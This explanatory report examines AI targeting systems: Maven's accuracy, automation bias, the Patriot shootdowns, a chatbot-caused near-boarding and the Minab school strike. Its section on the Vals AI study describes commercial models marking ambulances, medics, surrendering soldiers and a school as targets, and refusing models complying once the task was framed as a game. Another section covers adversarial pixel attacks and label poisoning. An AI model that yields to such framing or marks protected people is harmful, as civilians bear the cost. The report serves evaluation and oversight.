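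Delays elsewhere in the kill chain also limit the gain. Suppose a strike takes 240 minutes, of which analysis takes 120, approval 30 and the flight 90. Software that cuts the analysis to five minutes makes that step 24 times faster, but the whole strike still takes 125 minutes, about half as long as before. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is one half, so faster analysis alone could at most double the overall speed. Nor would it shorten the flight to Iran and back, which took some US bombers more than 30 hours.

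In this example, a commander could gain more time by shortening approval, but that would also leave less time to notice a mistake.

Even a real rise in strikes may not bring a war closer to its end. A force that hits 400 empty depots has a higher strike count than one that destroys ten working missile launchers. Bateman recalled that the Pentagon had misled itself with body counts in past wars. Manson warned that striking many targets quickly does not settle questions such as whether the enemy is willing to keep fighting, and that people who start wars they expect to be short often end up in longer ones.

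US officials have also made claims about the campaign's effects. Caine said it destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defences, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). He said in the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) that US forces had achieved their three objectives of destroying Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its arms industry. These claims are more relevant than a count of targets, but they were made by the people who ran the campaign, within days of the ceasefire. They also do not separate AI's contribution from that of the aircraft, weapons and years of planning.

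Maven and DASH are part of a wider Pentagon programme to connect the armed forces' sensors and weapons. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had not set concrete goals for the programme or tracked progress towards them, according to CSIS. The auditors also found that officials had limited knowledge of what others had learned from their experiments.

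## How accurate are the systems?

Little public evidence shows how accurate military targeting systems are, and much of it is old. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven's software identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers. In November 2026 outside researchers found that commercial models often marked civilians, ambulances and a school as military targets, but they did not measure the accuracy of any system in military use.

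### Three questions behind one figure

A claim that a system is "90% accurate" usually covers only one of the things a commander needs to know about a target.

The simplest measure of accuracy is whether the software has recognised the object. A vision model may correctly label a truck, but the truck could be carrying rockets, flour or wounded people. Whether it is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what, which a picture often does not show. The information may also be out of date. A truck can leave within minutes, and a barracks can become a clinic while a database still lists it as a barracks.

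These errors compound. Suppose the software labels 95% of the objects on a list correctly, 90% of those are lawful targets, and the information on 90% of those lawful targets is current. Then only about 77% of the list is correctly labelled, lawful to target, and based on current information.

Most published figures measure recognition, which is the easiest to test because testers can show the software pictures of known tanks and count the correct labels. To check whether objects are lawful targets, they need intelligence staff and lawyers to examine each one. To check whether the information is current, they need to know what was at the site on the day. The Air Force's DASH scores rate plans, so they do not measure any of these.

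### Why most detections can be false

Suppose software searches an area containing 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. It correctly flags 90 of the military objects (90%) and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 (5%). An analyst therefore receives 585 detections, of which only 90, or about 15%, are military. This share is called the precision.

| | Flags 5% of civilian objects | Flags 0.1% of civilian objects |
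|---|---|---|
| Military objects found | 90 | 90 |
| Military objects missed | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 495 | About 10 |
| Precision | About 15% | About 90% |
| Share of all objects sorted correctly | About 95% | About 99.8% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the first version as 95% accurate, although about five in six of its detections are wrong. Software that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate, because 9,900 of the 10,000 objects are civilian.

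Software that wrongly flags only a small share of civilian objects can still produce more false alarms than real detections when few of the objects it examines are military. Its precision, the share of flagged objects that are military, is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of all objects that are military, *r* is the share of military objects that the software flags, and *f* is the share of civilian objects that it flags.

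The same software can therefore do well in one place and badly in another. In Bateman and Manson, Manson described an argument she had heard about a war in the Pacific. If commercial ships have had time to leave an area of sea, nearly everything left there is hostile, and algorithms that cannot tell one ship from another may be good enough. The arithmetic supports this, provided the civilians really have left. With 100 enemy ships among 200, the first version in the table would correctly detect 90 and raise five false alarms, a precision of about 95%. Its precision would be much lower in a city, where civilian objects vastly outnumber military ones.

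Developers would need a better detector to turn the first version in the table into the second. Raising the minimum score for a detection would not be enough, because the software would then miss some of the 90 real targets as well.

### Maven's recognition rates

Early reports on Maven's accuracy conflict. The project sent its first algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017 to identify objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But Kraus wrote that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it with a contractor's help, though more than half its detections were still wrong. The Economist's *Point, click,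 destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and that in Afghanistan in 2018 the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

Both figures could be right if they measure different things. Software can recognise 80% of the real vehicles in a video and still be wrong in most of its detections, as in the invented example.

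*Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (Kyiv Independent, 2024) cites Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, using various types of image. Maven's rate was closer to 60%, and fell to 30% in snow. The article does not report how many images were tested or how often soldiers or Maven saw a tank where there was none, so readers cannot calculate the precision of either. The figures are also more than two years old and should not be used to judge Maven's current performance.

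Changes of terrain also made the systems less accurate. According to The Economist, models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms also had trouble recognising Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the US think tank SCSP, describes recognition software from before the 2000s as already sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain.

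A vision model learns from labelled pictures, so it does best on scenes that resemble them. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were not ready for snow or tanks, Manson told Bateman. US staff gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had suppliers retrain the algorithms overnight. One algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022, the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

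Retraining reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them. The Economist reported that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, people would have to reject 1,000 false alarms over an area of 100 square kilometres. The review does not give the number of correct detections, so the precision is again unknown.

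People miss things too. Just before a US drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When staff later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. During a raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. These cases suggest that software can protect civilians and soldiers by catching what tired people overlook, but they are selected anecdotes, so they don't show how often this happens.

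Official claims made since 2024, such as 5,000 targets in a day, are mostly about speed and volume. If 1% of those 5,000 targets were wrong, there would be 50 mistakes a day.

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence said it had developed a "civilian environment" layer for Maven and an AI assistant, which cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an army exercise. According to Shoker and Dorsey in *Testing the Limits*, nobody independent has verified this claim, and faster validation may be no more accurate.

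Journalists cannot easily obtain the missing figures. Kraus noted that Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. Manson told Bateman that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it is not. She said, for example, that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the autonomous drones the US was developing for the Pacific. The algorithms sometimes recognised Chinese destroyers, but the software arrived late and was hard to fit to different drones.

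### What the Vals AI study found

In November 2026 the San Francisco evaluation company Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, a test of 14 models from eight developers. Its researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, mainly wanted to know whether commercial models would take part in targeting, but some of their results also bear on whether models distinguish civilians from combatants.

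The first of three tests used a 3D scene of an imaginary battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, press, ambulances and medics. The models had to mark the military targets in frames from almost 200 camera views, which showed the scene as three kinds of drone would see it. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in a single scene, about 14 civilians. Several models marked surrendering soldiers.

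In the second test, models analyzed a series of drone images and reported whether people were visible. When a model reported people, a simulated strike followed and the model received the result. Opus 5.5 helped identify two small children and four adults, who were either civilians or surrendering soldiers, before it refused to continue. The researchers asked only whether people were visible, so a model could answer correctly every time and still direct strikes at civilians.

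The third test used real, publicly available satellite photographs of Minab in southern Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. On 28 February 2026 a strike, reportedly by US missiles, hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The photographs dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed the wall between the school and the compound, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Old imagery therefore cannot explain the models' mistakes.

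Each model had 32 trials. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that under standard requests, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of them (69%), while OpenAI's three models never did. No other company's model marked it even half as often as Opus 5.5. The researchers counted a mark when a box covered the building or a point fell within its outline. A loosely drawn box around the compound might therefore count as an attack on the school, even though a weapon aimed at the middle of the box could miss the building.

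The 32 trials all concerned one school, so they indicate how consistently a model marked that school but not how often it would mark schools in general. Chance could also have affected the results. If the trials were independent, a model that marked the school 9% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of never marking it in all 32.

The models seldom refused these tasks, and most of those that refused complied once the researchers called the exercise a game. Calling it a game also changed OpenAI's results at Minab. When told the photographs were part of a game, its three models marked the school 9, 11 and 13 times, and Opus 5.5 marked it 23 times. OpenAI's models may therefore have avoided the school at first out of caution, rather than because they recognised it better.

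Similarly, a model that draws a box around an ambulance may have failed to recognise the vehicle, or it may have recognised it and marked it anyway because the user had asked for targets. Better training pictures might fix the first fault, but fixing the second would require the model to treat ambulances as protected even when asked to find targets.

Jaff and Ozerov said they had not established how effective the models would be in a deployed weapon, nor specifically evaluated targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real US military work. They tested commercial models and had no access to the versions that developers adapt for governments. The tests included no officers, lawyers or intelligence databases. The results are good evidence that a civilian model can mark protected people and buildings when a user asks it for targets, but they do not give an error rate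 for Maven.

An Anthropic spokesperson called the results unacceptable and said the examples were "very clearly" against the company's rules. He said Anthropic bans users who break those rules and was already developing more safeguards, and that today's frontier systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company also said Vals had assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any military operation. OpenAI said it prohibits the uses Vals simulated and is developing more safeguards against misuse involving drones. Google said it had not designed its models for such purposes and bans their use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg. A Pentagon official declined to comment on the study but said the department was committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence.

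Two months earlier, Anthropic had published its own tests in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), including tests of finding where people are from fragments of information. The company concluded that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that had previously required scarce, highly trained experts. This is consistent with the Vals results, because a model can find a person whom most analysts would miss and still mark an ambulance as a target.

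### Decoys, altered images and corrupted data

Snow and jungle make targets harder to recognise, and enemies also try to fool the software deliberately. The cheapest method is to change what is in front of the camera. An army can put out inflatable tanks, cover real ones, or park a launcher where the software is likely to classify it as a lorry. The plastic sheets around the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia are an attempt to do this. A decoy makes the attacker waste a weapon, but camouflage can be more dangerous for civilians if it makes military and civilian vehicles look alike.

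Someone with access to the image file can instead alter the picture. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article (2026) about attacks on AI analysis of satellite images cites several studies of such weaknesses. One of them, Su, Vargas and Sakurai's *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2019), showed that changing a single pixel can make a network mislabel a picture. The study used small research images, so it proves that the weakness exists but not that the attack would work against Maven. An attacker would also have to gain access to the image somewhere between the satellite and the analyst.

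Language models have a related weakness. *Large language models can be easily distracted by irrelevant context* (Shi et al., 2023) reported that irrelevant details made models more likely to get a problem wrong. The models tested are now old, but intelligence files are full of irrelevant details, and an enemy who knows that software reads intercepted messages can add more.

Errors can also enter during training. If someone labels ambulances as troop carriers, even by accident, the model learns to flag ambulances confidently. According to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, commercial models are often too slow for real-time targeting and too large to run on a drone, and Vals considered their use to label large amounts of combat video a more immediate risk. A small detector trained on those labels could repeat the large model's mistakes on board a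 drone. To catch those mistakes, people would have to check a sample of the labels before training begins.

Missing data causes less obvious failures. When Maven's staff tried to build an algorithm to hunt submarines, they found that the hard drives on the navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission, The Economist reported. They eventually obtained the data and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, buoys and port cameras. Even a well-trained model can become less accurate as an enemy brings in new vehicles or changes how it hides the old ones.

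### What a proper test would measure

Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should examine the model together with its data, interface, users, command structure and pace of work. A model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do much worse in a headquarters processing thousands of outputs. They add that AI companies' safety tests generally leave out military decision support and the law of war.

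Testers would still test recognition first. They would need a realistic mix of objects, with far more civilian than military ones, and separate results for each type of terrain, weather and camera. They would count false alarms as well as correct detections, and search a sample of the areas where the software flagged nothing to find what it missed. They should also check the scores. If users read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the label is correct, about 800 of every 1,000 objects with scores near 0.8 should be labelled correctly.

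Testers could check the later stages with old cases in which investigators have since established what was at the site. They might leave an outdated entry in one file, put a clinic in a former barracks in another, and add a decoy to a third. Trained staff would work through the cases at wartime speed, and the testers would count how many errors reached the approved list. The same kind of staff should also do equivalent work without the software, and half of them should use the software first, unlike the crews in DASH 1.

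The staff can change the result substantially. In the invented example, suppose reviewers reject 80% of the 495 false alarms and keep 95% of the 90 real targets. About 86 real targets and 99 false ones remain, so precision rises from 15% to about 46%. If they approve everything, it stays at 15%. Nobody could tell which of these happens in practice from the supplier's figure for the software or the army's confidence in its officers.

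Low error rates take a lot of testing to confirm. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. They would need about 300 faultless cases to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to support the 0.1% false-alarm rate in the table. Three thousand frames of the same street would not be enough, because they are not independent. Testers would also have to repeat much of the work when a developer replaces the model or the force moves to a different region.

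Results from real strikes are also essential, but they are hard to interpret. Shoker and Dorsey note that the monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. That total does not show whether AI increased or reduced civilian deaths, because it also depends on the weapons, the choice of targets and how many people were nearby. Claims in AI's favour are also hard to verify. After a US strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team claimed that using AI on the drone's video would have saved them, but nobody can test that.

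Suppliers cannot run the full test alone, because only the armed force has the model, files, staff and strike reports together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of the Iran war that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", as Manson and Chang reported in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, according to IBTimes UK.

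The US armed forces have lost some of the people who could help check the systems' accuracy. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Armed forces have a good reason to keep detailed results secret, because an enemy who knew that Maven struggled in snow could wait for snow before moving its tanks. They could still show the full results to legislators or auditors with security clearance, and publish an overall error rate.

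## Does human approval catch the machine's mistakes?

Human approval catches some mistakes, but a recorded approval does not prove that anyone checked the target. In experiments, people have often given up a correct answer because a machine disagreed. In the spring of 2026, US officials found an AI error in an intelligence report only after aircraft had taken off to act on the report. Whether review works depends largely on the time, information, training and authority an armed force gives its reviewers.

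### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the software proposes as a target a barracks that has since become a clinic. The officer who reviews the file needs time to look beyond the summary page. She also needs information from outside the software, such as a new photograph or a report from someone who knows the town. If the summary and the map label both come from the same old database entry, comparing them will not reveal the mistake. She must be able to recognise a clinic from above and know which mistakes this software tends to make. She also needs the authority to refuse the target without damaging her career.

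If she lacks any one of these, she may well approve the clinic as a target. An extra hour won't help her much if she can only reread the summary, nor will a sharp new photograph if she has 80 more files to clear before lunch.

A reviewer's formal authority to reject a target may not be enough, because the two possible mistakes have different consequences for her. If she rejects a real missile launcher and it fires that evening, her commander will hear about it, but if she approves a strike on a clinic, nobody may find out for weeks. A headquarters that counts how many targets each shift approves adds to the pressure to approve. A commander can reduce that pressure by letting reviewers send back a doubtful file without having to prove the software wrong.

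### Why people trust software too much or too little

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it rather than from the technology itself. The greatest is automation bias, which can persist even when other evidence contradicts the software.

A reviewer with automation bias may act on a false alarm, or may miss something because the software did not flag it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors in students who monitored instruments during a simulated flight. When the automated aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, students using the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

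This happens partly because people learn from experience. If software has been right 200 times in a row, checking the next result feels like wasted effort. Rare errors are also harder to see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 16% of the objects when one image in ten contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

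Reviewers looking for the software's mistakes may have the same difficulty. At those rates, reviewers checking 1,000 proposed targets would miss 16 mistakes if the software was wrong about 100 targets, and three if it was wrong about ten. Better software would still leave fewer mistakes after review, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of the mistakes it made.

People often begin to distrust software after seeing it fail. *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use its forecasts, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. The troops in Somalia who disconnected Maven had good reason at the time. But a unit that keeps ignoring such software after it improves could ignore a correct warning that a shepherd has walked into view.

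### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, saw advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. People's response to the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

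A short introduction to AI might therefore make a doubtful officer overconfident. But Horowitz and Kahn's study can't show what a training course would do, because it did not assign people different amounts of knowledge. Those who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways too.

An experiment in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a targeting decision. Students and online volunteers saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one of the pictures had been marked and decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They could not look at the marked picture again, so they could check the robot's advice only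 against their memory.

The effect also appears among professionals who take advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically.

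These results carry over to military staff only in part. Officers know their equipment, follow procedures and answer for their decisions, which should make them more careful than online volunteers. They may also be tired, under fire or reluctant to contradict a superior, conditions that a laboratory does not reproduce. The size of an effect among students or doctors is therefore a poor basis for predicting the error rate in a headquarters, but officers are probably not immune to automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that the bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Their case studies include accidents involving Tesla's driver assistance, airliners, and US Army and Navy air defences.

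### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery hit a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the jet's flight path met very broad criteria. The battery also received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but almost no way to check the software's classification. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had no link to their battalion headquarters because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their training had covered how to recognise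 threats in general, but not how to spot false alarms.

In the second case, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, which was not an order to fire. But the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as they were ready. The officer had misunderstood which decisions humans still made.

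The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense as preparation for a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a low rate of misclassification was dangerous. The software and procedures have changed since then, so the incidents are not evidence of how well Patriot crews perform today.

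### Twenty seconds for each name

The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because they believed a missile was approaching. The Israeli officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine reported even shorter reviews, although the people on their lists posed no such immediate threat. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. By these accounts, officers mainly checked that the person was a man.

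The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about one in ten was wrong. If that rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked, about 3,700 were marked by mistake. Checking that a person is male would remove women from the list, but not a man who has the same name as a militant or uses a phone that once belonged to one.

The Israeli military disputes the officers' account of Lavender and says analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous officers, and outsiders cannot verify it without the army's records. The figure also excludes the time later spent searching for the person, but confirming that a man is at home does not establish that he belongs to an armed group.

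### How many reviewers would it take?

One person checking a thousand targets a day would have 86 seconds for each, which is too little to check it properly. Spending 20 minutes on each would take 333 hours of work a day, or 14 people on duty at all times. In general, checking *n* targets a day for *m* minutes each requires *nm* / 1,440 people on duty at all times, where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day.

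| Targets a day | People on duty, at 20 seconds each | At 5 minutes each | At 20 minutes each | At 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 18 | 70 | 209 |

Keeping 14 people on duty takes about 42 people in eight-hour shifts, before allowing for days off.

The table is illustrative and assumes that targets arrive evenly. With no spare time, 14 reviewers would fall behind in any surge. If half of the thousand targets arrived within six hours, 28 reviewers would have to be on duty at once. A proper check might also need 20 minutes each from an imagery analyst, an intelligence officer and a lawyer, which would triple the staff required.

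But staff check and approve many targets before a campaign begins, and then mainly need to confirm shortly before the strike that nothing has changed. About 4,000 of the targets in the Iran war emerged during operations, or roughly 105 a day. With five people on duty around the clock, one person could have spent an hour on each.

So when a force cannot check a thousand targets a day, the pace of its software is only part of the problem. The force also has too few reviewers or has done too little in advance. More reviewers would not help with urgent targets, though, because the Patriot crew would still have had only a minute to decide. Most of the checking for such decisions has to happen beforehand, when officers decide what the software may treat as a threat, load the codes that identify friendly aircraft and map the protected sites.

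### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN revealed the near-boarding of a Chinese ship in the Middle East in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The mistake began when an analyst at a US special operations command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

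The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Commanders are used to treating such reports as reliable, as Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out. The report went out across the US military during the war with Iran, and its readers handled it like any other.

Four sources told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the operation, officials read the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off.

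CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Homeland Security Newswire describes the supposed cargo as bound for Iran, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN did not specify a destination.

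Human review therefore missed the mistake at least once before catching it. The analyst had information from the manifest and could have compared it with the chatbot's answer. Later readers received a finished report and could not tell from its format that a chatbot had identified the cargo. If the report had noted the use of AI and shown the relevant lines of the manifest beside its conclusion, they could have checked one against the other.

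The last-minute discovery shows that people can catch such errors, but the published accounts mention no rule requiring the second reading. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. This case also doesn't show how often people catch such errors, because errors that nobody notices go unreported.

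Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials within days. On 23 September, Briseño (2026) reported in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that the lawmakers were concerned that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this might have led to faulty operations.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US House of Representatives heard testimony on the same problem two days before CNN's report. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the erosion of meaningful human control among the concerns. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, questioned the value of an approval button for someone without the time or information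 to use it well. Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, discussed audits and training. The witnesses offered expert judgement but no new measurements, so the case for each remedy still depends mostly on experiments outside the armed forces.

Checking against a **second independent source** is the safeguard with the clearest rationale. If two checks each miss 20% of errors independently, together they miss only 4%. If both rely on the same outdated record, they miss the same errors and the figure stays near 20%. Adding a second person is therefore not enough. *Automation bias and errors: are crews better than individuals?* (Skitka et al., 2000) found that two people monitoring an automated system together made about as many errors as one person alone. A second reviewer should have different evidence and reach a conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's.

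**Displaying the software's uncertainty** has mixed results. *Supporting Trust Calibration* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested 30 flight instructors in a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Those who saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence stalled less often and were quicker to abandon a response that was not working. But *Effect of Confidence and Explanation* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make their final decisions more accurate. A score can help only if it is accurate, the reviewer has information the model lacks, and the score stays in the file until the commander sees it.

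**Requiring reasons** can force people to think before they approve. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a related approach with 199 people who used AI advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice first, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but people liked the most effective designs least. In a headquarters, officers under pressure might paste the same reason into every file or have a language model write one. A reason is more useful if it has to name the evidence the officer checked.

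**Training** helps most when it includes failures. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) found that people who had experienced an aid's mistakes during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although some still followed wrong advice. The Patriot crew had no comparable practice with false alarms. Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The doctors' 20 hours of training, however, did not protect them from wrong advice. That study had no group of untrained doctors for comparison, so it cannot establish whether the training reduced the harm.

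Commanders can continue such training on the job by planting known errors among real files and counting how many their reviewers catch. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans for this purpose. Reviewers would see errors more often and stay alert, and commanders would learn the reviewers' error rate, which armed forces do not publish. A safeguard would have to ensure that no planted file could lead to a strike.

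**Machine checks of human work** use software to look for errors in people's conclusions. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, but the ship's Aegis system recorded it climbing. Software that compared the crew's reports with the radar data could have warned the captain of the contradiction.

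The evidence for this remedy in targeting comes mainly from such cases, not trials. False warnings could also delay urgent decisions, and reviewers who see too many will start to ignore warnings. For planned targets, though, a delay of a few minutes does little harm. Software could search every record for signs that a site has changed, if it has access to those records. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had flagged changes at the Minab site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database.

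## What went wrong in the strike on the school at Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US target records still listed the building as part of a naval base. Officials who worked on the Pentagon's inquiry blame outdated intelligence, a rushed target list, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on Maven. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so most of what is known about the decisions comes from unnamed officials.

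### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. According to TIME (2026), satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016. Human Rights Watch (2026) examined about 40 public images of the site taken over 25 years. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the walls and separate entrances appear to have been complete by 2017, and that an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The pupils included children of military families and local children whose parents chose the school for its low fees.

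The US record of the compound predated the wall. The compound entered the database well over ten years ago, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, The New Arab's summary of CNN's reporting. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 logged them in a tool that wasn't linked to the main target database. The Decoder reported that staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

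In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to settle the target list. Central Command (Centcom) made the Guard's navy a high-priority target. According to Middle East Eye, the *New York Times* reported that Centcom officers produced the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

Air strikes across Iran began at 9:45 local time. The provincial governor said missiles hit the school at 10:45, according to Amnesty International UK. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran.

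The *New York Times* also reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the wall, and perhaps the painted playground. Its age would then be only part of the explanation, since someone also had to look at the imagery closely or compare it with an earlier picture to notice these features.

### How many people died

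In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 dead. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, the unborn child of a pregnant teacher, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils killed, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

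Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian deaths, counted at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy next to it. Its researchers identified victims by name and rebuilt family trees to link siblings and parents. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including those of at least 123 children.

Other totals are higher. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. According to Human Rights Watch, Iranian authorities told the *New York Times* that at least 175 people had died. US lawmakers repeated that number in October. A total slightly below 160 has the best support, because the prosecutor's figure and Airwars' are almost the same and Airwars based its count on names.

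### Why the old record survived

The main US target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand, The Decoder reported. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The 2019 note could reach a target planner only if someone knew it existed and copied it into MIDB.

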